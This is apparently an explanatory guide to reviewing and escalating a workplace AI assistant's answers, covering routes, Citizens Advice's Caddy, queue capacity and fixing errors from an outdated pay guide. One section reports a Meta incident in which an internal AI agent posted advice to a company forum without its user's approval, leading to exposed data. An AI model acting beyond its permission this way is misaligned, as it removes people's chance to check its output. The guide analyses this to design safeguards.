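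With a 50% catch rate, Alderway's reviewers stop 60 of the 120 errors in their queue. Adding two minutes to each review for the form would cost another £1,000 a week. If the form raised the catch rate to 60%, reviewers would stop 12 more errors at about £83 each, the same cost per error as the original reviews.

Alderway can't predict its own catch rate from the experiments on review design, because none of them tested its reviewers on its documents. If its reviewers catch 50% of wrong answers, they approve the other 60 each week. Those answers carry a reviewer's name, so staff may be less likely to question them than unreviewed ones.

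## Building an escalation route with enough capacity

Alderway's reviewers have to escalate a question when they can't find a current document that settles it. Escalating helps only if someone with the right knowledge or authority receives the question and answers it before the employee acts.

### The parts of a route

Reviewers need escalation triggers they can observe, such as two documents that conflict, a missing fact about the case, a sum above a set limit, or an employee who disputes the answer. "Escalate if you are unsure" is a weak trigger, because a fluent wrong answer can make a reviewer feel sure. Work in some risk tiers needs no trigger, because it already goes to a specialist or manager.

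The route should send cases to a role with a named deputy, so that they don't sit unread while one person is on holiday. Questions about what a rule means go to the content owner or a specialist, and requests for an exception go to a manager with the authority to grant them.

Suppose Dana Reed, an Alderway employee, moves from five days a week to three on 1 October. Full-time staff get 30 days' leave per calendar year, and staff who work three days a week get 18. Dana has taken 20 days and asks the assistant how many she has left. The assistant applies the part-time figure to the whole year and replies that she has already taken two days too many.

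| Part of the route | Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The leave policy has no rule for a change of hours during the year |
| Who receives it | The HR leave specialist, or the deputy if the specialist is away |
| What travels with it | Dana's question in her own words, the assistant's answer, the cited page and its date, what the reviewer checked, the date her hours change and the leave she has taken |
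| Deadline | 4 p.m. on Wednesday, because Dana must confirm a holiday booking on Thursday |
| What happens meanwhile | Dana neither cancels nor books any leave, and the reviewer blocks the answer |
| Who can stop the work | The reviewer can block this answer, and the assistant's product owner can switch off questions about changes of hours |
| How the answer returns | The specialist sends the answer and the calculation to Dana and the reviewer, and asks the content owner to add the missing rule |

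The specialist gives Dana nine months at the full-time rate (22.5 days) and three months at the part-time rate (4.5 days). That makes 27 days, so she has seven left.

The interim instruction should favour whichever action is easier to undo. Waiting a day would do Dana little harm, but she might not be able to rebook a cancelled holiday. A supervisor who doesn't know whether a driver may legally start a shift should give the work to another driver until the answer arrives. If the specialist misses a deadline, the case should pass to the next person on the route and should never count as approved.

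Both Dana and the reviewer need to see the outcome. Otherwise, the reviewer will escalate the same question next month or approve the same mistake.

### How Caddy works

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, built a route that sends every AI answer to a more senior person. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains why. Trainee advisers used to message a supervisor whenever a case was too complex for them. As demand rose and experienced supervisors became scarce, replies slowed and clients waited longer.

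An adviser using Caddy types the question into the office's usual chat program. Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and the charity's own guidance, and a language model drafts a reply with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments and clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with the comments and explains the answer to the client. The adviser sees only the comments if the supervisor rejects it, according to the software's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

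Withholding rejected drafts from advisers is worth copying, because they can't act on an answer they haven't seen. But the supervisor reads the AI's draft before forming their own view, which makes mistakes easier to miss.

*Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities, reports that an audience asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice replied that the supervisor is a crucial safeguard where accuracy matters most. Supervisors also keep the service within its accreditation for immigration advice, because a qualified organisation remains responsible for what the client hears.

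#### The trial

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit, developed Caddy further with the charity and tested it in a randomised controlled trial. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, with a control group for comparison. i.AI's own summary, *Caddy*, gives the main findings:

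- 80% of responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision.
- Caddy and the supervisor together took about four minutes to produce, check and return an answer.
- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

According to UKAuthority, advisers themselves reported whether they could resolve the issue. They knew whether they had Caddy, which could have influenced their answers. Greater confidence helps a nervous trainee, but a confident adviser can still give a client the wrong advice.

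It is also hard to keep the groups in such trials separate. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) reports that people in some control groups borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test, and suggests assigning whole teams to each group instead of individuals. Alderway should do the same if it tests an escalation route, because colleagues who sit together will share answers.

#### Why 80% approval doesn't mean 80% accuracy

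The 80% approval rate measures supervisors' opinions of Caddy's drafts, although Stanford Law School treats it as meaning that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. Supervisors approve some wrong drafts, and they reject some correct ones because the wording is clumsy or the question was vague.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 850 are correct. Two groups of supervisors could both approve 800 of them and still pass on very different numbers of errors:

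| | Expert supervisors | Less expert supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts approved, out of 850 | 785 | 700 |
| Wrong drafts approved, out of 150 | 15 | 100 |
| Total approved | 800 | 800 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 1.9% | 12.5% |

To separate these cases, someone who hasn't seen the supervisor's verdict has to check a sample of approved and rejected drafts against the right answer. The team behind the UK government's public chatbot measures accuracy separately from users' opinions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%. In a survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful.

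i.AI now also reports a 90% approval rating for Caddy, in *Building better frontline services*. That figure comes from advisers, so it measures how much they like the tool and shouldn't be set beside the supervisors' 80% as evidence of improvement.

#### Conflicting claims about time saved

The published time savings for Caddy differ because they refer to different things. i.AI's summary of the trial says an answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. It describes this as much faster than human research and typing, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

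Stanford Law School reports that response times fell by 50%, "from 10 minutes down to 4 minutes", but that is a fall of 60%. *Building better frontline services* states that Caddy halved response times in the trial. If four minutes is half, the original time was eight minutes, not ten.

Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), which republished a Sky News story, reports that the average length of a phone call fell from eight minutes to four. VUX World's podcast *Responsible AI, Real Results with Citizens Advice* instead describes a 50% cut in "average handle time", a call-centre measure that usually includes both the call and the work after it.

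The four-minute figure is therefore the best supported, and the size of the saving remains uncertain. Alderway can't use either to plan staffing, because a supervisor may have spent one minute or three on an answer that came back in four. It should record supervisors' working time separately from advisers' waiting time.

#### Bottlenecks and self-approval

Caddy speeds up research, but each answer still needs a supervisor's approval. Stanford Law School reports that some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced staff. It also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and perhaps later a chatbot for clients with basic questions.

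The promised human checking seems to have become less strict since then. In early descriptions, a supervisor reviews every answer, whereas *Building better frontline services* describes a tool that sends answers for human checks "when needed". By then, over 40 local offices were using Caddy and more than 70 others were waiting for it. Continuing to check every answer at that scale would require many more supervisors.

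Self-approval is reasonable for an adviser who could answer the question unaided, but the assistant may save that adviser little time. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), about a trial at England's Department for Education, points out that an assistant doesn't save time on simple questions that staff can already answer from memory, and recommends that users be able to recognise inaccurate answers. An assistant often helps most with questions whose answers the user is least able to check.

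A bank of approved answers could save more review time, because one careful review serves everybody who asks. But an answer about benefit rates can be correct in March and wrong in April, and an answer for a single tenant may be wrong for a couple. Each stored answer therefore needs a content owner, an expiry date and a statement of who it covers. If the source changes before then, the software should withdraw the answer.

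Some rejections also call for changes to Caddy itself. Stanford Law School lists vague questions and gaps in Caddy's two sources among the tool's problems. The team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions and was considering adding more sources. Both changes would reduce supervisors' work, and supervisors would still check Caddy's answers.

### When the assistant should hand over the question

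The assistant can escalate a question itself by declining to answer and passing it to a person. It should do this when it finds no current source, when its sources conflict, or when the answer depends on a manager's discretion. It should also hand over messages that need action, such as a request for a disability adjustment or a report of an injury, even if it could summarise the policy well.

If an assistant only says it can't answer, the employee has to find help alone. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues tested a chatbot with staff who help people claim public benefits. When a question is outside its scope, the chatbot replies "I don't know the answer" or gives a link. That is better than an invented answer, but an employee with a deadline also needs to know who will answer and when. Alderway's assistant could reply: "The leave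 policy doesn't cover a change of hours during the year. I have sent your question to the HR leave team, who will answer by 4 p.m. on Wednesday."

An abstention can also change how people treat the assistant's other advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed results from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

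One group received advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help. In fact, the software picked two of the third to sixth decisions at random and showed these participants the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

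| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as more expert (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The effect of abstention clearly differed between the two kinds of participant. But the fall from 73.4% to 68.1% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that abstaining puts off people who know little about a subject.

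For the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in accepting advice. When their own first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. For those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that continual advice is tiring to evaluate, and these experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference has no clear explanation.

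The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so greater acceptance was harmless or helpful. At Alderway, it would also mean accepting more wrong answers. The abstentions were also random, lasted only a few minutes, and didn't offer a person to ask. Pilot results should be reported separately for specialists and other staff, because an average could show no change even if abstention made payroll officers more receptive and warehouse staff less so.

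### Meta and answers that reach people who didn't ask

An assistant that can post its own answers can bypass the escalation route. At Meta in March 2026, an internal AI agent answered an employee's question on a company forum without approval from the engineer using it. Someone followed its wrong advice and exposed company and user data.

Much of this account comes from the press. The Information broke the story after seeing internal communications and an incident report. The Verge adds that the reply was meant only for the engineer who had used the agent, and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Accounts of the details differ. The Verge reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*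 says the person who followed the advice had also posted the question. In *Incident 1471* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, treats the whole sequence as alleged.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson stressed that the agent took no action beyond giving an answer. The spokesperson also said that the employee who dealt with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a footer that identified it and the employee's own reply in the thread.

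Even on Meta's account, the label didn't prevent the harm. A label shows that software wrote the answer, but not whether anyone has checked it. Colleagues on a work forum may reasonably assume that whoever brought in the answer has read it. The agent removed the engineer's opportunity to test the advice before sharing it, or to decide not to share it.

Alderway should let its assistant reply to the person who asked, but require human approval before an answer goes to anyone else, including through posts in team channels, group emails and entries on shared pages. The strongest way to enforce this is to let the assistant save drafts but not publish them. A written instruction to seek approval is weaker because the assistant may not follow it.

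The approver also has to be able to judge the answer. At Meta, approval might have changed nothing if the engineer giving it had no more expertise than the agent. The approver should try technical advice on a test system before approving it. Any change to who can see sensitive data should need its own approval, wherever the advice came from.

### How much capacity the route needs

The previous estimate for Alderway's 1,000 weekly reviews was 167 hours, at ten minutes each. If the short review form cuts the average to six minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours. Alderway should adopt the shorter time only if reviewers still catch as many errors.

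Figures from other organisations can understate how long review takes. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes pilots in which advisers at a debt charity generated over 500 letters with AI. More than 45% needed no changes, and a further 47% needed edits of less than two or three minutes. Those minutes cover only editing, so an employer that used them as the whole review time would leave no time to read the letter or check its facts.

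#### Why a busy specialist becomes slow

Suppose the reviewers, other staff and the assistant all send HR questions to one specialist, who can handle ten an hour. Even if an average of eight arrive each hour, a backlog can form because they don't arrive evenly. If none arrives between 9:00 and 9:30, the specialist can't use that time to answer the ten that arrive at 11:00.

A simple model of a queue gives the average time from a question's arrival to its answer:

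average time in hours = 1 ÷ (cases the specialist can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

At eight arrivals an hour, the average time is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half an hour. At 9.5 arrivals, it is 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two hours. Only six minutes of either average is spent working on the case, and the rest is waiting.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the specialist is busy | Average time to an answer | Share of cases that take over an hour |
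|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 61% |

The last column matters for deadlines. If Alderway promises an answer within an hour because the average is 30 minutes, it will break that promise for about one case in seven.

A small increase in cases can therefore cause a long delay. Over a 35-hour week, eight cases an hour is 280 cases, and 9.5 an hour is about 333. The assistant could add those 53 cases by handing over about 0.5% of the 10,000 questions whose answers staff now use each week, so the team that sets the threshold for abstention should agree it with the specialist first.

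#### What the model assumes

The model, known as an M/M/1 queue, assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times average six minutes but vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. The specialist is assumed to take cases in order and have no other duties, nobody gives up waiting, and the queue has run long enough for its average length to settle. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, settling would take weeks, so a queue that starts empty would at first be shorter than the model's result.

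Real queues depart from these assumptions, so answers can come sooner or later than estimated. If every case took exactly six minutes, the average time to an answer would fall from 30 minutes to 18 at eight arrivals an hour, and from two hours to about one at 9.5. Longer cases slow answers even when the specialist is no busier. If cases took 20 minutes on average and the specialist were still busy 80% of the time, an answer would take an average of 100 minutes.

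Escalations from a shared assistant are especially likely to violate the assumption that questions arrive independently. If one bad page causes the assistant to give 40 employees the same wrong answer, and they all escalate it, the specialist receives four hours of work at once. The software should group those questions into one case and send the answer to everyone who asked.

#### How to shorten the queue

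Specialists can answer cases much faster if they share a queue. When two specialists have separate queues, each receiving eight cases an hour, a case takes 30 minutes on average. If they share one queue of 16 cases an hour, the average falls to about 17 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both can answer the same questions, so Alderway might train a payroll specialist to answer questions about leave as well.

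Alderway should plan for its specialists to be busy no more than about 80% of the time. The idle time keeps waits short, although it will look wasteful to a manager who counts idle hours. When specialists are busier than that for more than a few days, the manager can add a trained deputy, correct the pages that generate the most questions or stop the assistant from answering on a topic that causes trouble. Stopping it may lengthen the queue at first, because employees will bring those questions to a person.

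Urgent cases can go to the front of the queue, but someone has to limit how many count as urgent. Moving one case forward makes the others wait longer, and if reviewers mark half of all cases urgent, the label stops helping.

### Why staff may not escalate

Even a well-staffed escalation route depends on people being willing to use it. Delay is the simplest deterrent, since an employee who expects to wait two hours may accept a doubtful answer already on the screen. The queue then shrinks because people have given up on it, and a manager could mistake this for an improvement. Managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were similarly less inclined to request a further review when it had a cost.

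Fear of looking difficult or incompetent also keeps people quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom could recall feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen negatively. Forty interviews can't establish how common this is, but a reviewer who would have to admit "I don't understand this policy" could easily have the same fear.

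It is harder to question an answer once a senior person has accepted it. Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000), in *Error, Stress, and Teamwork in Medicine and Aviation*, found that 97% of pilots rejected hierarchies in which senior people aren't open to input from juniors, compared with 55% of consultant surgeons. The survey measured attitudes, and people may behave differently under pressure. Still, it suggests that deference depends partly on profession and training, so an employer may be able to reduce it. At Alderway, a junior reviewer should be able to block an answer that a director wants to use, and the specialist should settle the matter.

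Managers can also punish caution without meaning to. If Alderway's reviewers catch 60 errors a week and question 10% of the 880 correct answers, they raise 88 false alarms, so more than half of the answers they question are correct. A manager who complains about each false alarm will encourage reviewers to approve doubtful answers, which creates no immediate work for anyone.

Records of questions can also discourage staff from asking them. SCVO reports that Citizens Advice uses a dashboard of the questions advisers ask Caddy to identify gaps in each person's knowledge. That could help the charity offer the right training. But staff who believe a manager will hold their questions against them will ask fewer, so Alderway should keep such records out of performance reviews.

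The best-known example of reporting without punishment is in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, controllers and others, and removes the reporters' names. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected a great many reports, but because reporting is voluntary, their number can't show how often mistakes happen or whether the system has reduced them.

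Hospital research shows how easily a manager could misread such reports. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors across eight hospital units. Units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson argued that this was because nurses in those units felt able to discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. Eight units are too few for firm conclusions, but the finding is a good reason not to reward the team with the fewest escalations.

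Alderway could adopt a similar rule. Nobody would face discipline for an honest mistake with the assistant if they reported it promptly, or for escalating an answer that proved correct. The rule would not cover deliberate concealment. Employees should also be able to send a case directly to the specialist, because they may fear disappointing their own manager.

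## Settling conflicting answers and correcting affected work

Staff will sometimes escalate a case because the assistant has given two conflicting answers. Suppose that on 14 April two Alderway depot managers, Lena and Omar, each ask what staff earn for working a bank holiday. The assistant tells Lena it is twice the normal rate and tells Omar it is one and a half times. Someone has to settle the rate, then find out who else received the wrong answer and what they did with it.

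### From two answers to one ruling

1. Lena and Omar pause anything that depends on the rate, such as submitting a timesheet. If something can't wait, they choose the option that is easier to undo.
2. A reviewer saves both exchanges in full, with the earlier messages in each conversation, the time, the account and the version of every document the assistant retrieved. A screenshot of the answer would leave out most of this.
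3. The reviewer compares the facts that each manager supplied. If Omar had mentioned agency staff, for example, both answers could be right.
4. The reviewer compares the retrieved documents. The managers shouldn't do this themselves, because one may not have permission to see the other's documents.
5. The reviewer classifies the conflict and sends it to whoever can decide it.
6. That person gives a ruling, which states the rule, whom it covers, when it took effect and which document contains it. Lena and Omar both receive it.
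7. The reviewer records the conflict, its cause, the ruling and any change that follows.

The reviewer should look for the rule instead of choosing the better of the two answers, because both may be wrong.

Lena and Omar turn out to have asked the same question about staff on the same contract. Lena's answer came from the current pay guide, which includes the 1 April rate increase. Omar's came from last year's guide, because a copy was still in a folder that only some depots use. The pay manager, the guide's content owner, confirms that the rate is now double.

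### Five kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Example | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same meaning | "Four weeks' notice" and "28 days' notice" | The reviewer | Usually nothing |
| Different facts supplied | Only one employee mentioned working part-time | The reviewer, after confirming the facts | The assistant's instructions, so that it asks for the missing fact |
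| Outdated or inaccessible document | Last year's pay guide | The content owner decides which version applies | The product owner removes the old copy or corrects the permissions |
| Contradiction in the organisation's rules | The travel policy allows taxis after 9 p.m., but the finance manual says 10 p.m. | The two content owners, or an executive if they disagree | One document states the rule and the other links to it |
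| Question that calls for judgement | How much time off is "reasonable" after a bereavement | The manager with authority over the case | The assistant explains the policy and refers the decision to that manager |

The reviewer should consider these in order, because ruling out the first two takes minutes and doesn't involve anyone else. Small differences in wording can still matter. "Four weeks" and "28 days" are the same, but "one month" can be 31 days.

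If there is good reason to keep contractors from opening the staff handbook, the content owner can publish the few rules that apply to them in a separate document instead of widening access.

When two official rules contradict each other, the ruling also has to cover actions employees have already taken. An employee who took a taxi at 9:30 p.m. followed a policy that was in force, so Alderway should pay the fare even if the content owners now choose 10 p.m. When managers make different judgements, such as one granting three days' leave and another granting five, both decisions can stand, and the record should give the reasons so that HR can spot unfair differences. The assistant shouldn't turn either figure into a general rule.

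### What Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about

An outdated internal wiki also led to Amazon's March 2026 incident, in which an engineer acted on advice that an AI tool had taken from it. Amazon publicly disputed the *Financial Times*' reporting, stating that none of its recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only this one involved AI tools.

The newspaper had reported a wider pattern of AI-related incidents. Roytburg adds details from internal documents obtained by CNBC. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

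The accounts conflict on whether Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. The newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports that Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told *Fortune* these engineers need no such approval. Amazon also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements are false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless describes the extra reviews as introduced by Amazon.

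Both accounts could be accurate if Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, but neither explains the difference. An Amazon engineer who read both the briefing note and the public statement would have had two answers to a simple question about their own work, and only someone with authority over the rule could say which was correct.

Senior approval might not have prevented the original mistake, because a senior engineer who didn't know that the wiki was out of date could have approved the same change. In its statement, Amazon reports that it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but it doesn't mention whether anyone else had received the same advice. Alderway should check this whenever it finds an outdated source.

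### Why another AI answer can't settle the conflict

Omar could ask the assistant again, but it would search the same folder and probably give him the old rate. Repeating a question mainly helps with errors that vary from one run to the next. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model's errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong options. The model can give the same plausible wrong answer every time.

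Alderway can estimate that asking the assistant every question three times and taking the majority answer would remove less than 10% of its errors. About 400 of its 500 weekly errors come from questions that the assistant always gets wrong, and voting would correct none of these. The other 100 come from questions that it answers correctly about 80% of the time. If the software asked each of those questions three times, independently, at least two answers would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Errors on those questions would fall from 100 to about 52, and the weekly total from 500 to about 452.

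Checking an answer with another company's model is a less independent check than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

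Newer results support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Colombian law questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 75% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
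| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Voting improved on the average model, so it has some value when you don't know which model is best. Using the best model alone would have worked better, though. The last row also shows that a correct answer was nearly always available, but voting often discarded it.

*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark focuses on unusual cases, so shared failures are probably less common in routine work.

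AI models from different providers don't necessarily make different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that using an auditor model from another family did not reduce shared errors. Across the six arrangements it tested, the gain from adding a second stage ranged from 3 points, where the stage's errors overlapped most with those of the model it replaced, to 10 points, where they overlapped least. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but Alderway can measure the overlap on its own test questions before it pays for a second model.

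A second model may also repeat last year's rate if it reads the same old pay guide, so Alderway shouldn't close a case because two models agree. The second model is still useful because Alderway can send disagreements to a person.

### How people respond to visible conflicts

Alderway also has to decide whether the assistant should tell employees when its sources or answers conflict. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Some of its wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

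People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, and still accepted 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but only three wrong answers contained them. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so something else about those answers may explain part of the difference. No correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't measure how often contradictions lead people to reject correct answers.

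Links to sources also helped. Adding them reduced acceptance of wrong answers that had no explanation from 78.2% to 68.2%, and raised acceptance of correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, so an employee who sees a conflict may not investigate it.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion when answers agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave an overall verdict, and some participants also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not those two verdicts agreed.

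When the parts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the parts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants treated agreement as proof, and office staff could do the same with three citations, even if all three lead to copies of one outdated page.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found that people responded more strongly to disagreement when separate AI advisers gave their opinions. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. Each adviser was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time. The table covers participants who saw three advisers and whose first answer differed from the majority's.

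| Task | Advisers | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Income | Split two to one | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | Split two to one | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% |
| Dating | Split two to one | 65% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people much better at resisting a wrong majority, but also less willing to follow a correct one. The researchers didn't assign the splits at random, and advisers probably disagreed more on harder cases. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and some participants described conflicting advice as confusing.

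Conflicting or detailed evidence can also reduce trust without making people more careful. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence from research papers. Participants trusted the AI less, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. The study was small, so it may have missed a modest change.

Since 95% of the assistant's answers are correct, warning staff about every small variation would cast doubt on thousands of good answers a week. Alderway should show a conflict only when it affects what the employee would do. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the disagreement means for reliability. Omar's screen could read: "Two versions of the pay guide give different rates. Please don't submit timesheets until the pay team confirms the rate, by 4 p.m.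 today." He may trust the assistant a little less afterwards, but he won't have to work out which guide is correct.

### Finding and notifying everyone affected

Once the pay manager has ruled, the product owner should first stop the assistant from using the old guide. Otherwise it will keep giving wrong answers while the team corrects the earlier ones. If the product owner can't remove the guide quickly, they can block questions about bank holiday pay.

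The product owner then searches the assistant's logs for answers based on the old guide. A second search, by topic, can find wrong answers that the first missed, such as those given after an employee pasted the old rate into the conversation. The logs won't show who heard the rate from a colleague, so the team should also search the completed work. Payroll can list every timesheet that used the old rate since 1 April, whether or not the manager asked the assistant.

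Each person who received the wrong answer should get a direct message, because a general notice that "the pay guide has changed" is easy to ignore, especially for someone who thinks they have already checked. The message could read: "On 9 April the assistant told you that bank holiday pay is one and a half times the normal rate. Since 1 April it has been double. Have you used the old rate in a timesheet, a shift offer or any document? Please reply by Thursday." It should also link to the current guide and name someone who can help. If a manager doesn't reply, the team should check their timesheets instead of assuming that they didn't use the old rate.

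#### Protecting the privacy of staff questions

The logs that help Alderway find affected staff can also reveal a pregnancy, a debt or a complaint about a manager. Both versions of the GDPR require an employer to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The product owner should therefore search by document version first and open conversations only when necessary. The person who sends the corrections needs the recipients' names, the dates and the wrong answer, but rarely the full questions.

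Lena and Omar shouldn't see each other's conversations unless they choose to share them. If the conflict had concerned sick pay, the reviewer could have told the content owner that one employee had a phased return to work, without naming the illness. The permanent record of a ruling doesn't need employees' names. Corrections should go to each person privately, because a list of recipients could reveal who asked about a sensitive subject.

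Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but makes errors harder to trace. If Alderway kept them for only seven days, its search on 14 April would miss most of the answers from the first week of the month. It could delete conversation text early and keep a record of the account, the time and the document versions for longer. That record is still personal data, so Alderway should restrict access to it, set a deletion date and tell staff about it. For errors older than the records, a general notice and a search of completed work may be the only options.

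### One old pay guide and 40 wrong answers

The first search finds 46 answers that drew on the old guide. Eight concern rules that haven't changed, and the other 38 give the old rate. The topic search finds two more that give the old rate, so there are 40 wrong answers, each to a different manager. The managers' replies and the payroll records show that 12 managers have acted on the wrong answers.

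| What the manager did | Managers | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted Easter Monday timesheets for staff who have since received their pay | 4 | Payroll pays the difference and explains it to the staff |
| Submitted Easter Monday timesheets for staff who get paid on 30 April | 5 | Payroll changes the rate before payday |
| Offered shifts for the May bank holiday at the old rate, which some staff declined | 2 | The managers offer the shifts again at the correct rate |
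| Copied the old rate into a rota guide | 1 | The manager replaces the guide and tells everyone who has it |

The other 28 managers have not acted on the answer yet, but they still need the message because they may use the rate in May.

The number of answers understates how many people the error affected. The four managers in the first row submitted timesheets for 26 employees, who each worked eight hours at a normal rate of £14 an hour. Each employee is owed another £56 (0.5 × £14 × 8), and the total owed is £1,456. Three other managers had used the rota guide without asking the assistant, so they don't appear in its logs. Payroll finds their timesheets by searching for the old rate.

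Some consequences are harder to reverse. If another employee has already taken one of the May shifts, the manager can't simply give it back to the person who declined it. HR should decide what to offer that person instead and tell them why they received the wrong rate.

Alderway can close the case when the team has accounted for all 40 answers, payroll has checked every affected timesheet, and the assistant has passed a new test. For the test, the product owner should ask about bank holiday pay several times in new conversations, from both Lena's and Omar's accounts. Alderway can then add the question to the weekly set it uses to detect unexpected changes.

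Removing this copy won't prevent the same problem with the next policy. Whenever content owners publish a new version, they should search for older copies and withdraw them. Software can help with the search. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes a method that extracts individual facts from each document and records where each one came from. If two documents give different values for the same thing, such as the bank holiday rate, the software identifies both.

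In tests on specially prepared document collections, the method found contradictory passages behind several correct answers. Alderway could use such a warning to correct a document before the assistant gives anyone the wrong answer. The method can't determine which document is right, and it can miss a conflict if two documents use different names for the same thing. It could also flag legitimate differences, such as separate pay rates for Ireland and the UK, so the content owner would still have to read both documents and decide.

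## Measuring whether review and escalation work

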